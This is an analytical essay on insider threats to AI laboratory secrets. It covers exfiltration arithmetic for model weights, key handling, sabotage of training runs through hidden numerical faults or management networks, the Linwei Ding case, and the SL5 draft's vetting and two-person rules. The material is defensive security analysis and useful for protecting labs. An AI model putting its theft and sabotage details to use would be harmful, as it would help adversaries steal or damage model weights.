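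The headcounts are invented, but technicians would make up a growing share of the staff at any laboratory where AI replaces research staff faster than robots replace technicians. So far that looks likely. OpenAI's agents already handle many of its shorter research tasks, while Microsoft's repair robots are still a research project.

The number of people falls from 1,250 to 350 in one case and 225 in the other, and an intelligence service that wants a person inside the company has to choose among those who are left. Most of them would have jobs more like Greenglass's or Koval's than Fuchs's.

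## What data-center and security workers could reach

A foreign government might want to steal or damage five things at an automated laboratory: the model weights, the encryption keys that protect them, the algorithmic insights behind the model, the hardware, and the training runs that produce the next model. The workers who remain on site come near different ones depending on their jobs, but often could not easily take what they are near.

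| Asset | Workers who come near it | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and saved copies of them | Data-hall technicians, disk handlers, security engineers | The size of the file, encryption, limits on outgoing traffic |
| Encryption keys | Security engineers | Chips that use a key without revealing it |
| Algorithmic insights | Security engineers, and guards and cleaners in the offices | These jobs don't require the ideas |
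| Hardware | Technicians, visiting engineers, builders, delivery crews | Stock records, inspection of new parts |
| Training runs | Technicians, electricians, network staff, security engineers | Automatic tests, saved copies to restart from |

### A file nobody can memorize

A technician could not draw a model from memory, as Greenglass drew his lens mold. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, or two trillion bytes, which is enough for two trillion weights at one byte each. Reading them aloud at one a second would take about 63,000 years. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, their size makes weights unusually easy to defend. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group.)

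Copying a model's weights takes no understanding of them, and a copy includes every number, even though nobody at the laboratory could explain what most of them do. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, points out that a thief can run the model at once and adapt it without further research, and that the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

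Laboratories keep many copies of a model, called checkpoints, because a training run needs a recent one to restart after a failure. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and the most widely used security standards do too little to protect it. The foundation recommends treating the machines that store checkpoints as some of the most sensitive on the site. RAND's framework, at the second of its five levels, requires weights to be kept on servers and never on laptops. This rule keeps the weights away from most office staff, but people who open the servers could still reach them.

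How long a theft over the network takes depends on the connection. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, so

time = 16 trillion bits ÷ bits sent per second.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Two terabytes of weights | 2,000 pages of plain text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | under a hundredth of a second |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | a twentieth of a second |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | half a second |
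| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 5 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 48 seconds |

The last column assumes 3,000 characters per page. A slow connection can delay theft of the weights for months, but it barely delays theft of a document.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues relies heavily on slow connections. It puts every machine that can read the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside a larger network that has no internet connection. Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how fast data can leave, even if nobody notices the theft. Each company chooses its own limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. It also has to allow for a thief who stores the weights less precisely, which shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

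The limit only works if the model is much larger than whatever the enclave has to send out in normal use, and that condition would be harder to meet in an automated laboratory. Suppose 10,000 AI agents each write 50 tokens, or pieces of words, every second, at four bytes a token. Together they produce 16 megabits a second, and a connection fast enough for that output could also carry out the weights in under 12 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping most of the output inside, for example by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning, or by sending out only plans for experiments and having weaker models run them. If 95 percent of the text stayed inside, the connection could be twenty times slower, and stealing the weights would take 231 days.

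Monitoring traffic inside the cluster is a poor substitute for limiting traffic at its edge. The chips in a training run exchange so much data that companies' usual monitoring tools may not keep up, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying out a drive in their pocket. Carrying two terabytes out of the building in ten minutes moves data at an average of 27 gigabits a second. The better a laboratory protects its network, the more an intelligence service gains by recruiting a technician or disk handler on site. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would also create a legitimate reason for drives to leave. It confines each enclave to a single site and requires any transfer too big for the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, which somebody has to carry.

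### Keys are small

If a laboratory encrypts every drive that holds weights, a disk handler who steals one gets two terabytes of data that can't be read without the key. Keys are commonly 256 bits long, or 64 hexadecimal characters. A key that size fits on a slip of paper, a determined person could memorize it, and it is small enough to pass through any limit on network traffic.

Security engineers look after these keys, much as Walker looked after the key cards in his radio room. Walker could photocopy his cards. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to store their keys in a separate protected part that the rest of the server cannot read, which would stop a security engineer from taking a key home. Someone with the authority to use the key could still have the system decrypt the weights at work.

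Different workers would often hold the drive and the key, so a spy would have to recruit two people, which is much harder than recruiting one. If an approach to any one worker succeeds one time in twenty, two separate approaches both succeed only one time in 400. The laboratory loses this protection if one person can both read the weights and copy them elsewhere. A few security engineers may be able to do both, as Snowden could with the NSA's files, which probably makes them the most valuable recruits among the remaining staff.

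### Whether standing beside a server gives access

Encryption protects weights on a drive, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Confidential computing is meant to close most of this gap with hardware that keeps data encrypted outside the protected parts of the chips, so that the machine's operator can't read it. People who work on AI companies' security disagree about how well such designs protect weights from someone in the data hall.

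Defenders of the big cloud companies cite Amazon's Nitro System, the design of its cloud servers. Amazon promises "zero operator access", meaning that none of its staff can read a customer's data. It built the restrictions into the hardware, and no administrator account can override them, even for maintenance. NCC Group, a British security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine those claims, and no sign that an Amazon employee could get such access to any machine. On this view, a technician with a badge for the data hall can only replace parts.

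Skeptics doubt that such designs would withstand an attacker with unlimited physical access to the machine. Some believe that a moderately skilled team with that access to a typical rack could read the weights running on it. They also cite a paper in which Anthropic described what data centers would need to resist physical tampering, and infer that the company doesn't think current ones are good enough. In laboratory tests, researchers with unlimited physical access have repeatedly defeated protections in hardware now on sale.

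The skeptics' best support comes from Thiergart and colleagues, who note that manufacturers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks a product is supposed to resist. Buyers therefore have no promise from the maker that a chip will withstand a person with tools. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depends partly on the server's main processor. The draft standard calls for tamper protection around every part of the chip where data exists unencrypted, but manufacturers need years to design such features. IAPS adds that independent researchers have trouble studying how well AI hardware resists some of these attacks because the makers keep the designs secret.

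Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different attackers. A technician who acts alone, has an hour or so at a machine and must leave it working probably can't get at the weights on a well-run cloud system. Being near the machine and having an ordinary badge don't help him much. The model is also too big for one server, so tampering with one would give him only part of it. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, a two-terabyte model needs at least ten chips, and so at least two of the usual eight-chip servers.

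The skeptics have the stronger case when the attacker is a national intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation with the resources of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. Such a service could supply the skill and equipment and ask the technician only for time with the machine, much as the makers of Stuxnet reportedly needed only someone to install a pump. Among the twenty experts who advised RAND, some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the most advanced physical protections were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against governments.

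Amazon's promise also covers only Amazon's staff, so it doesn't protect a company that rents its servers against that company's own security engineers, who decide which programs may read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues deal with this by allowing only tested and cryptographically signed programs to run inside a weight enclave and banning interactive coding there, so that an engineer could not simply log in and copy the weights.

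### What a technician learns about the research

Algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights because people need them to do their work, so the ideas exist in code, documents, messages and memories. In one example from the RAND report, an overheard phone call could have leaked the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

These insights are also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 over a year, so a rival who stole a year's worth of methods could get roughly as much from 100,000 chips as it would otherwise get from 280,000. The rival would still need chips, data and engineers to use the methods, so insights are worth less than weights to a country or company that lacks these.

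Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, one for each of five kinds of attacker. Each level adds to the one below and assumes that the company already protects its weights to the same standard.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, and monitoring software on important computers |
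| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sensitive research goes only to the teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorized people |
| 4 | 100 people with a year, up to $10 million and the help of a state | Separate encryption for each compartment, so that a planted employee can reach only one |
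| 5 | 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion | Nobody works in more than one top compartment, and work on protected ideas happens only at approved sites |

The sums describe the attacker's budget, not the laboratory's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on expert judgment because there are few public thefts to study, so the boundaries between the levels are rough. A company can also aim for different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

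Need-to-know rules are a modern version of the Manhattan Project's compartmentalization, and they suit data-hall work well. A technician can replace a processor without knowing anything about the training method it runs, whereas a researcher has to know why the method works to improve it. The machine has no drawing on it that explains the model, and watching it run reveals very little. Technicians therefore probably learn almost no research from being near the servers, although they have the best physical access to them.

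A data-center worker can learn the kind of information Koval could report. He may know how many chips a run uses, how they are connected, how long the run lasts and when new equipment is due. A foreign analyst can use the number of chips and the length of the run to work out how much computing went into a model. For example, a run on 100,000 chips for 90 days uses 216 million chip-hours. A rival could use such figures to judge how far behind it is, but not to work out how to catch up.

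Guards and cleaners have little to do with the servers but may learn more about the research, because some of them work in the offices. RAND's experts worried about visible screens and overheard talk, and David Smith showed in Berlin what a guard can do in empty offices at night. This risk should shrink as AI systems replace researchers, because there would be fewer whiteboards to photograph and conversations to overhear. More of the research would be in files and AI agents' logs, where the security engineers who manage those systems could reach it.

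Workers could also get protected information from AI assistants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI tool with broad access to a company's code might reveal such information to unauthorized users. A technician whose repair software also answered general questions could ask it about the research, as Greenglass asked the scientists, and would get a good answer unless the company had carefully restricted what the software could read.

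### Parts and training runs

The hardware is the only asset of the five that thieves are already known to be taking in quantity, mostly for its resale value. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, cites expert estimates that criminals have taken more than $100 million worth of components since June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts the figure in the hundreds of millions and reports that some of the equipment goes to China. The two estimates may cover different periods. New chips stolen from trucks give their buyers computing power but contain no weights, so these thefts matter more for export controls than for keeping models secret. They do suggest that a worker who knows delivery times could sell that information.

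Parts entering the site are a bigger risk to a laboratory's secrets. IAPS warns that an attacker could tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation. A cluster of 100,000 chips might need ten to fifty repairs a day, and if each used one new part, that would be 3,650 to 18,250 parts a year, not counting upgrades. Technicians could unknowingly install an altered part, and a visiting engineer could bring one in deliberately. The experts who advised RAND thought amateurs would find it much harder to tamper with hardware than to attack through software, because tampering takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence, all of which a government can arrange.

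Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to reject any built-in software that the manufacturer has not signed, even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. This would stop some altered parts from working. It would not help if the manufacturer's own staff had made the change, and it does not cover pumps or power supplies.

Sabotage requires less access than theft, but a crude attack on one server achieves little, because it delays a training run no longer than an ordinary failure does. At Meta, an ordinary failure stalled the run for about ten minutes. If running a chip costs $2 an hour, a cluster of 100,000 costs $200,000 an hour, so a ten-minute delay costs about $33,000. An electrician who cut the power for a day would cost the company $4.8 million if nothing else broke. The loss would be painful, but the attack would be obvious and the run could continue afterwards.

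A hidden fault would be worse than an obvious one. Meta's engineers took up to several days to trace some accidental numerical errors. Someone who could cause similar errors on purpose might spoil weeks of work, because they could be mistaken for the ordinary failures of a large cluster. A technician would struggle to do this reliably, because he would need to know which errors the automatic tests would miss and which would damage the model without stopping its training.

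Administrators have more scope for sabotage than technicians. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an attacker who controls the management network, which staff use to restart and update servers, could spread damage across a whole cluster. According to IAPS, an attacker could also steal the weights through this network. The foundation's list of AI-specific incidents includes altering a checkpoint, which would change the model itself. A laboratory can detect changes to a stored checkpoint by keeping a short mathematical fingerprint of the file somewhere else, if the same person can't alter both.

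Even a false alarm would be expensive. A laboratory that suspects sabotage must either stop the run, losing $200,000 an hour while it investigates, or continue and risk training a damaged model. The foundation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates this decision, and a manager under pressure may prefer to blame a strange result on another hardware fault.

### Who has been caught

The best-documented thief of AI secrets is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. The pages were design documents, closer to insights than to model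 weights, and described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer.

*When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) explains that Ding used his normal credentials and approved tools, such as cloud storage, so he did not have to break into anything. Even a one-megabit connection could send 2,000 pages of plain text in less than a minute, so a bandwidth limit designed to protect model weights would not have stopped him. Prosecutors said the material would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. He could use it because he was an engineer, whereas a cleaner who took the same pages would have needed a buyer who understood them.

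It is doubtful that Ding was a spy. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, and in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out those seven counts for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The prosecution had treated Ding's application to a Shanghai government program to attract talent as important, but the judge saw no sign that his colleagues in China were connected to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand for now.

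Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The prison term is far shorter than the 200 months that Jinchao Wei received for espionage. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

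Prosecutors have charged three more engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. They allege that the engineers moved confidential data to unauthorized places, including Iran, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

There appears to be no public case of a data-center worker stealing model weights, even though such workers have had access to the machines for years and the weights of leading models are worth a great deal. This is some evidence that the obstacles are real, but it could also mean that most thieves so far have wanted designs for a business of their own, as Ding did, and had no use for someone else's finished model.

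The lack of cases is still weak evidence that nobody has tried. According to IAPS, most AI companies did not have to report security incidents at the time it wrote. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. The engineers' cases became public because Google noticed suspicious activity and reported it. Ding's uploads crossed Google's network, where software can record them, but a drive carried out in a pocket leaves no such record unless someone at the door checks for it.

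## What vetting and physical controls can do

An AI company can vet people before it hires them, then control which rooms they enter, who goes in with them and what they carry out. Thiergart and colleagues combine these measures in their draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), published in March 2026.

### The rules in the SL5 draft

Under the draft, a company gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, depending on how close the job brings someone to the protected models and the systems that guard them. Level 1 covers ordinary office access, and level 5 covers the custodians who handle model weights. Every worker fills in a private version of Standard Form 86, the US government's long security clearance questionnaire on relatives, debts, foreign contacts and other topics. The company then checks the answers against the sources a private employer may lawfully use.

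| Level | Vetting | What the worker agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background form | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | Background form | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Background form, plus interviews with the worker and with references | Telling the company about travel, needing a second person's approval for some actions |
| 5 | The same as level 4 | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

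The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and more often at higher levels, reaching every 13 months at level 5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose behavior raises concern. Monitoring at work also tightens with level, from occasional checks of criminal records and accounts to close observation of what level 5 staff do on protected systems. A team of security, legal and personnel staff can suspend someone's access.

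Any equipment with a network path to protected information must be in a Red Zone, which is built to an adapted version of the government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks radio signals. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and nobody may use a wireless device inside. People enter through a small vestibule with interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Equipment without such a path can stay in a Black Zone, which may be in the same building.

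Only people at level 5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Two authorized people must be there at all times so that nobody is alone with a protected asset, a rule called two-person integrity. Everyone else, including level 4 staff and engineers from equipment makers, needs a level 5 escort for the whole visit, and the company logs what they do.

### The arithmetic of working in pairs

Suppose an intelligence service has recruited two of the 100 people who may enter a data hall. If people go in alone, a recruit makes 2 percent of the visits. If the company draws pairs at random, the number of possible pairs is

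100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950,

and only one of them consists of the two recruits. They get the hall to themselves on one visit in 4,950, which is 99 times less often than a lone recruit would.

This can still happen at a busy site. A cluster with ten repairs a day and two visits per repair has 7,300 visits a year, so the two recruits would go in together once or twice a year. With fifty repairs a day, it would be about seven times. They could use the chance only if the repair took them to a useful machine and they knew about each other, and a careful handler would not tell them about each other without good reason.

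With pairing, a recruit is also in the hall more often, since about 4 percent of random pairs include at least one. Almost all of those recruits have an honest partner, so the protection depends largely on what the partner notices. A guard who escorts a visiting engineer can see him replace a board but can't tell whether the new board is genuine.

The figure of one in 4,950 also holds only if nobody can influence the draw. If staff choose their own partners, the recruits can always work together. The 100 workers then form 50 pairs, and the recruits' pair makes 2 percent of the visits, the same share as a lone recruit would have made. Letting people choose their shifts has a similar but smaller effect. If both recruits volunteer for a night crew of five, that crew has only ten possible pairs, and the recruits have the hall to themselves on one in ten of the crew's visits.

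Regular partners create another problem, because one can recruit the other. A recruit with a random partner has a 1 in 99 chance of being paired with the other recruit. If he works with the same friend every week, and attempts to recruit a friend succeed one time in five, he is about twenty times as likely to have a partner who will cooperate. Walker did something close to this when he recruited Jerry Whitworth, an old Navy friend. The US government guidance that the SL5 draft builds on suggests rotating the people who share these duties.

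If every group must include level 5 staff, and only 20 of the 100 workers hold that level, two recruited technicians from the other 80 never get time alone in the hall. An intelligence service would have to recruit from the 20 instead. If it recruited two of them, one in 190 random pairs drawn from the 20 would consist of both recruits. A small top level is easier to vet thoroughly, but if the vetting fails, two recruits are more likely to be paired than they would be in a larger group.

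The draft applies the same principle to work done at a desk. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must hold level 5. A company can enforce this by splitting a key. To split the combination 7319, for instance, a computer gives one custodian a random number, say 4821, and gives the other 3598. Adding the numbers digit by digit, without carrying, produces 7319. Neither custodian can learn anything about the combination from one number alone.

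### How the Navy came to insist on pairs

During Walker's career, the US Navy required two people to be present when secret documents were destroyed. Walker copied his key cards before that step, so the rule would not have stopped him even if everyone had followed it.

After the arrest in May 1985, Navy Secretary John Lehman told commanders to enforce the rule strictly. He also announced random inspections aboard ships and in buildings where people handled secrets, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*. Nearly 900,000 of the million people in the Navy Department held security clearances, and Lehman planned to eventually halve that number. By January 1986, the Navy had also replaced about half of its roughly 1,250 custodians of communications security manuals in what it called a precaution, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation*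 (1986).

The Defense Department set up the Security Review Commission that June to review security across all the services. *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), the commission's report, recommended that nobody work alone where top-secret material was in use or stored, unless a senior official granted an exception. It also recommended tighter control of copying, for example by having two people present at the machine. Until 1975 the department had required special authorization for anyone who handled cipher material, but it dropped the requirement because the paperwork seemed to outweigh the benefit. The commission recommended restoring a narrower version.

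The date when the Navy extended two-person control to the keys themselves is harder to establish. A veteran named Boyd, commenting on the blog Schneier on Security (2005), remembered the change as a result of Walker's arrest and called it a "scheduling nightmare" that divided everyone into two groups. One person's memory is weak evidence, but it fits with NSA's decision in 1988 to put more emphasis on such control. The full rule requires two authorized people to be present the entire time anyone is handling keys or the maintenance manuals for cipher machines.

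### Would the controls have stopped the earlier spies?

The table below applies the main controls to four of the spies, assuming that someone had run each control competently.

| Control | Greenglass | Koval | Seborer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background form and interviews | Probably. He had joined the Young Communist League at sixteen. | Probably. People in Sioux City could have known that his family had moved to the Soviet Union. | Possibly. A Navy commander later tried to remove him as a security risk. | No. He had an excellent record and was not yet a spy. |
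| Rescreening every 13 to 18 months | Too late. His last wartime delivery came 13 months after he reached Los Alamos. | Probably too late. He was at the two plants for 17 months. | Probably too late. He was at Los Alamos for little more than a year. | Possibly. Six to eight checks would have fallen due before he retired. |
| Need-to-know rules and zones | No. The drawings came to his bench. | No. His job took him across the zones. | Partly. They kept him to a few groups. | No. Handling the keys was his job. |
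| Two people always present | No. He drew from memory. | No. He could remember what he saw. | Probably not, if he relied on memory. | Probably, until he recruited a partner. |
| Searches at the exit | Not for sketches. Perhaps for the uranium. | No, unless he carried notes. | Unknown, because nobody knows what he delivered. | Not in practice. He got papers past Marine guards. |
| Reports from people around him | Possibly. A fellow soldier said Greenglass had tried to recruit him. | Unlikely. Nobody is known to have suspected him. | Unlikely. Nobody at Los Alamos is known to have suspected him. | Yes, but 17 years after he started. |

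The Army's main mistake with Greenglass, Koval and Seborer was admitting them to the Manhattan Project. Koval was a trained Soviet agent before he joined the Army, and Greenglass had been a Communist since his teens, so both had something in their past for an investigator to find. Once they were inside, controls on rooms and papers did little to stop them, because they memorized most of the information they took.

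Walker's case was mainly a failure to control access. According to USNI News, he had a top-secret clearance for cipher work and had passed the Personnel Reliability Program, a psychological evaluation for people who work around nuclear weapons. His efficiency reports were all excellent. His money troubles came later, when a bar he had opened was losing money, so a better check at the start would not have flagged him. By then his job let him be alone with the key lists.

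The DoD Security Review Commission thought that people recruited after they had their clearance were the greater and more probable threat. Among other remedies, it proposed a reliability program for other sensitive jobs, modeled on the one for nuclear weapons, which it said had proved effective. Walker had passed the nuclear weapons program, which weakens that claim. The commission's other proposals, such as keeping people from working alone, fit his case much better.

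A thief has to copy a file or carry out a drive to steal model weights, as Walker had to copy a card. Two-person rules and searches at the door are therefore more useful against this kind of theft than they would have been against Greenglass's sketches. They are also suited to stopping people like Mordechai Vanunu, who photographed a plant over two nights, and David Smith, who waited for the embassy offices to empty. They protect research ideas far less, so careful vetting matters more for the few people who still know those ideas.

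Reports from colleagues and relatives take few resources to collect, but an organization has to take them seriously. When Barbara Walker finally spoke to the FBI in November 1984, the agent noted that she had been drinking and graded her information as not worth following up. Her report stayed in a file in Boston until a supervisor, doing a routine check of inactive cases a month later, sent it to Norfolk.

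The commission found the same weakness in the Defense Department. In virtually every recent spy case, a supervisor had known of conduct that might have exposed the spy if someone had recognized and reported it. Only about 4 percent of cleared contractors had ever reported adverse information about their staff. Some feared lawsuits if they did. The commission suggested drop boxes, telephone lines and rewards, so that workers could raise concerns without going through their boss.

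### What a private employer can't find out

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be good enough against the intelligence services they have in mind. A company can't search government intelligence files to learn whether a job applicant's friend is a foreign intelligence officer. Official investigators in 1985 had more authority than a private employer has, yet some state and local authorities refused to give the Defense Department records of criminal cases that had not led to convictions.

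State law restricts employers further. In California, where several leading AI developers are based, employers need a worker's written permission to buy a report on their character and reputation from an outside agency, and the report generally can't include convictions more than seven years old. A separate California privacy law gives employees rights over the data their employer holds about them. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which would affect the locks on many secure doors. The SL5 draft lists these laws as an unsettled obstacle to monitoring. Companies can still vet their staff under these laws, but thorough and repeated checks become slower and easier to challenge in court.

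The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, updated in June 2026, offers two ways around the problem. The first is a formal partnership in which government investigators do the vetting. This gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. The second is the private scheme of five levels, which a company can start without the government, although it would work much better if agencies shared what they knew.

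The US government has since offered some help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships may include help with vetting staff, shared intelligence about threats, and better physical security at data centers. The agencies can choose which of these to provide, and companies have no right to any of them. The memorandum also does not change the law on whom the government may investigate, so a company that wants its technicians vetted like intelligence officers may still have to wait for Congress.

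### Labor, delay and fairness

Working in pairs roughly doubles the labor. If a big cluster needs between seven and 35 repair technicians on the payroll, the rule raises that to between 14 and 70. A guard post staffed around the clock takes ten people instead of five. Each extra person is also another possible spy. If each technician has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming one, going from 35 to 70 raises the chance of having at least one from 3.4 to 6.8 percent. The extra labor and risk are reasonable in exchange for making a lone theft much harder, but a company should take them into account.

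Escorts would be an even greater burden. On a strict reading of the draft, a visiting engineer would need two level 5 people in the room, so a four-hour repair would take eight hours of their time. Escorts would be unmanageable on building sites. If 5,000 construction workers needed one for every group of ten, the company would need 500 level 5 staff per shift. In practice, it would have to wall off the unfinished halls and inspect each one before bringing in anything secret.

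Managers who are short of escorts may raise more people to level 5. In 1985 the DoD Security Review Commission found that offices and contractors were requesting clearances for people who had no need to see secrets, partly to avoid escorting them. It recommended banning the practice. A laboratory that did the same would lose much of the benefit of a small trusted group while appearing fully compliant on paper.

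Vetting also takes time. In 1985 an investigation for a top-secret clearance took 90 days on average. The Defense Department was supposed to reinvestigate about 700,000 people every five years, but it was completing roughly 27,000 reinvestigations a year, and at that rate it would have needed 26 years to reach everyone. An automated laboratory has fewer people to check. A company with 100 people at level 5 would need only about 92 rescreenings a year to meet the 13-month interval. New hires would still have to wait, and if a laboratory depends on short-term contractors, the check might take up much of each contract. The draft allows provisional access in the meantime, with extra safeguards.

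A strict two-person rule can be dangerous in an emergency. If coolant is leaking onto live equipment, nobody should have to wait for a second technician. The government guidance tells organizations to consider emergencies like this before they require two approvals. An exception for emergencies needs care, because a spy could cause a small one to get a few minutes alone.

Vetting may do the most harm to honest people who look suspicious. Suppose a site has 2,000 workers, two of whom are spies, and a check flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of everyone else. It will flag about 100 honest workers and one or two spies, so only about one flagged person in 63 is a spy. Dismissing everyone flagged would be unjust to nearly all of them, but ignoring the results would make the check pointless.

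Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard. An employer may struggle to confirm a school record or former address in another country, so an honest applicant can fail for lack of paperwork. The 1985 commission recommended that only citizens receive standard clearances, and that recently naturalized people from hostile countries wait five years or have ten years of history that investigators could check. It admitted knowing of relatively few cases in which the looser rules had let in a hostile agent.

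A rule based on birthplace would not have excluded Greenglass, Koval or Walker, who were all born in the United States. Family abroad can still give a recruiter something to offer, as when Jinchao Wei's handler proposed a trip to China for Wei and his mother. Companies can reasonably ask about such ties and offer support to the people who have them, but a company that excluded all of those people would lose many of its best staff and remain exposed to most of the spies in this history.

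### Gaps in the standards, and what companies do now

Most data centers follow security standards that predate the current kind of AI training. NIST, the US standards institute, has begun drafting guidance on AI data center security. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft warns that the scale of AI work creates vulnerabilities that ordinary corporate security frameworks may not fully address. The Foundation for American Innovation advises companies to start from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and document where the links between AI chips, and the networks that manage them, need additional controls. It also notes that, except at classified sites, current data center standards rarely call for enough protection against stray electronic signals.

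The SL5 draft fills some of these gaps but not others. Its June edition has 43 controls, chosen because they take years to prepare. Electricians and mechanics maintain power, cooling and fire systems that several Red Zones might share, and Thiergart and colleagues have yet to decide how to separate those systems. They let a company's own security chief certify its Red Zones, but ask whether that certification means much compared with government approval. A security chief under pressure to open a hall on time would have a conflict of interest.

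No leading AI developer appears to meet the SL5 standard yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short, and that on the present path AI systems will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the Substack newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts the leading companies at roughly RAND's Level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and some insiders but not a capable state. Both are outside judgments, and the Institute is promoting its own standard.

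Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, although this does not commit their employers to follow it. According to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training program MATS, the SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with leading developers. It wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a laboratory that needs SL5 may be running before this option is available.

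California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights, as Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* explains. The law sets no minimum security level. Outsiders can therefore read what a company promises but can't easily learn about specific practices, such as whether its technicians work in pairs.
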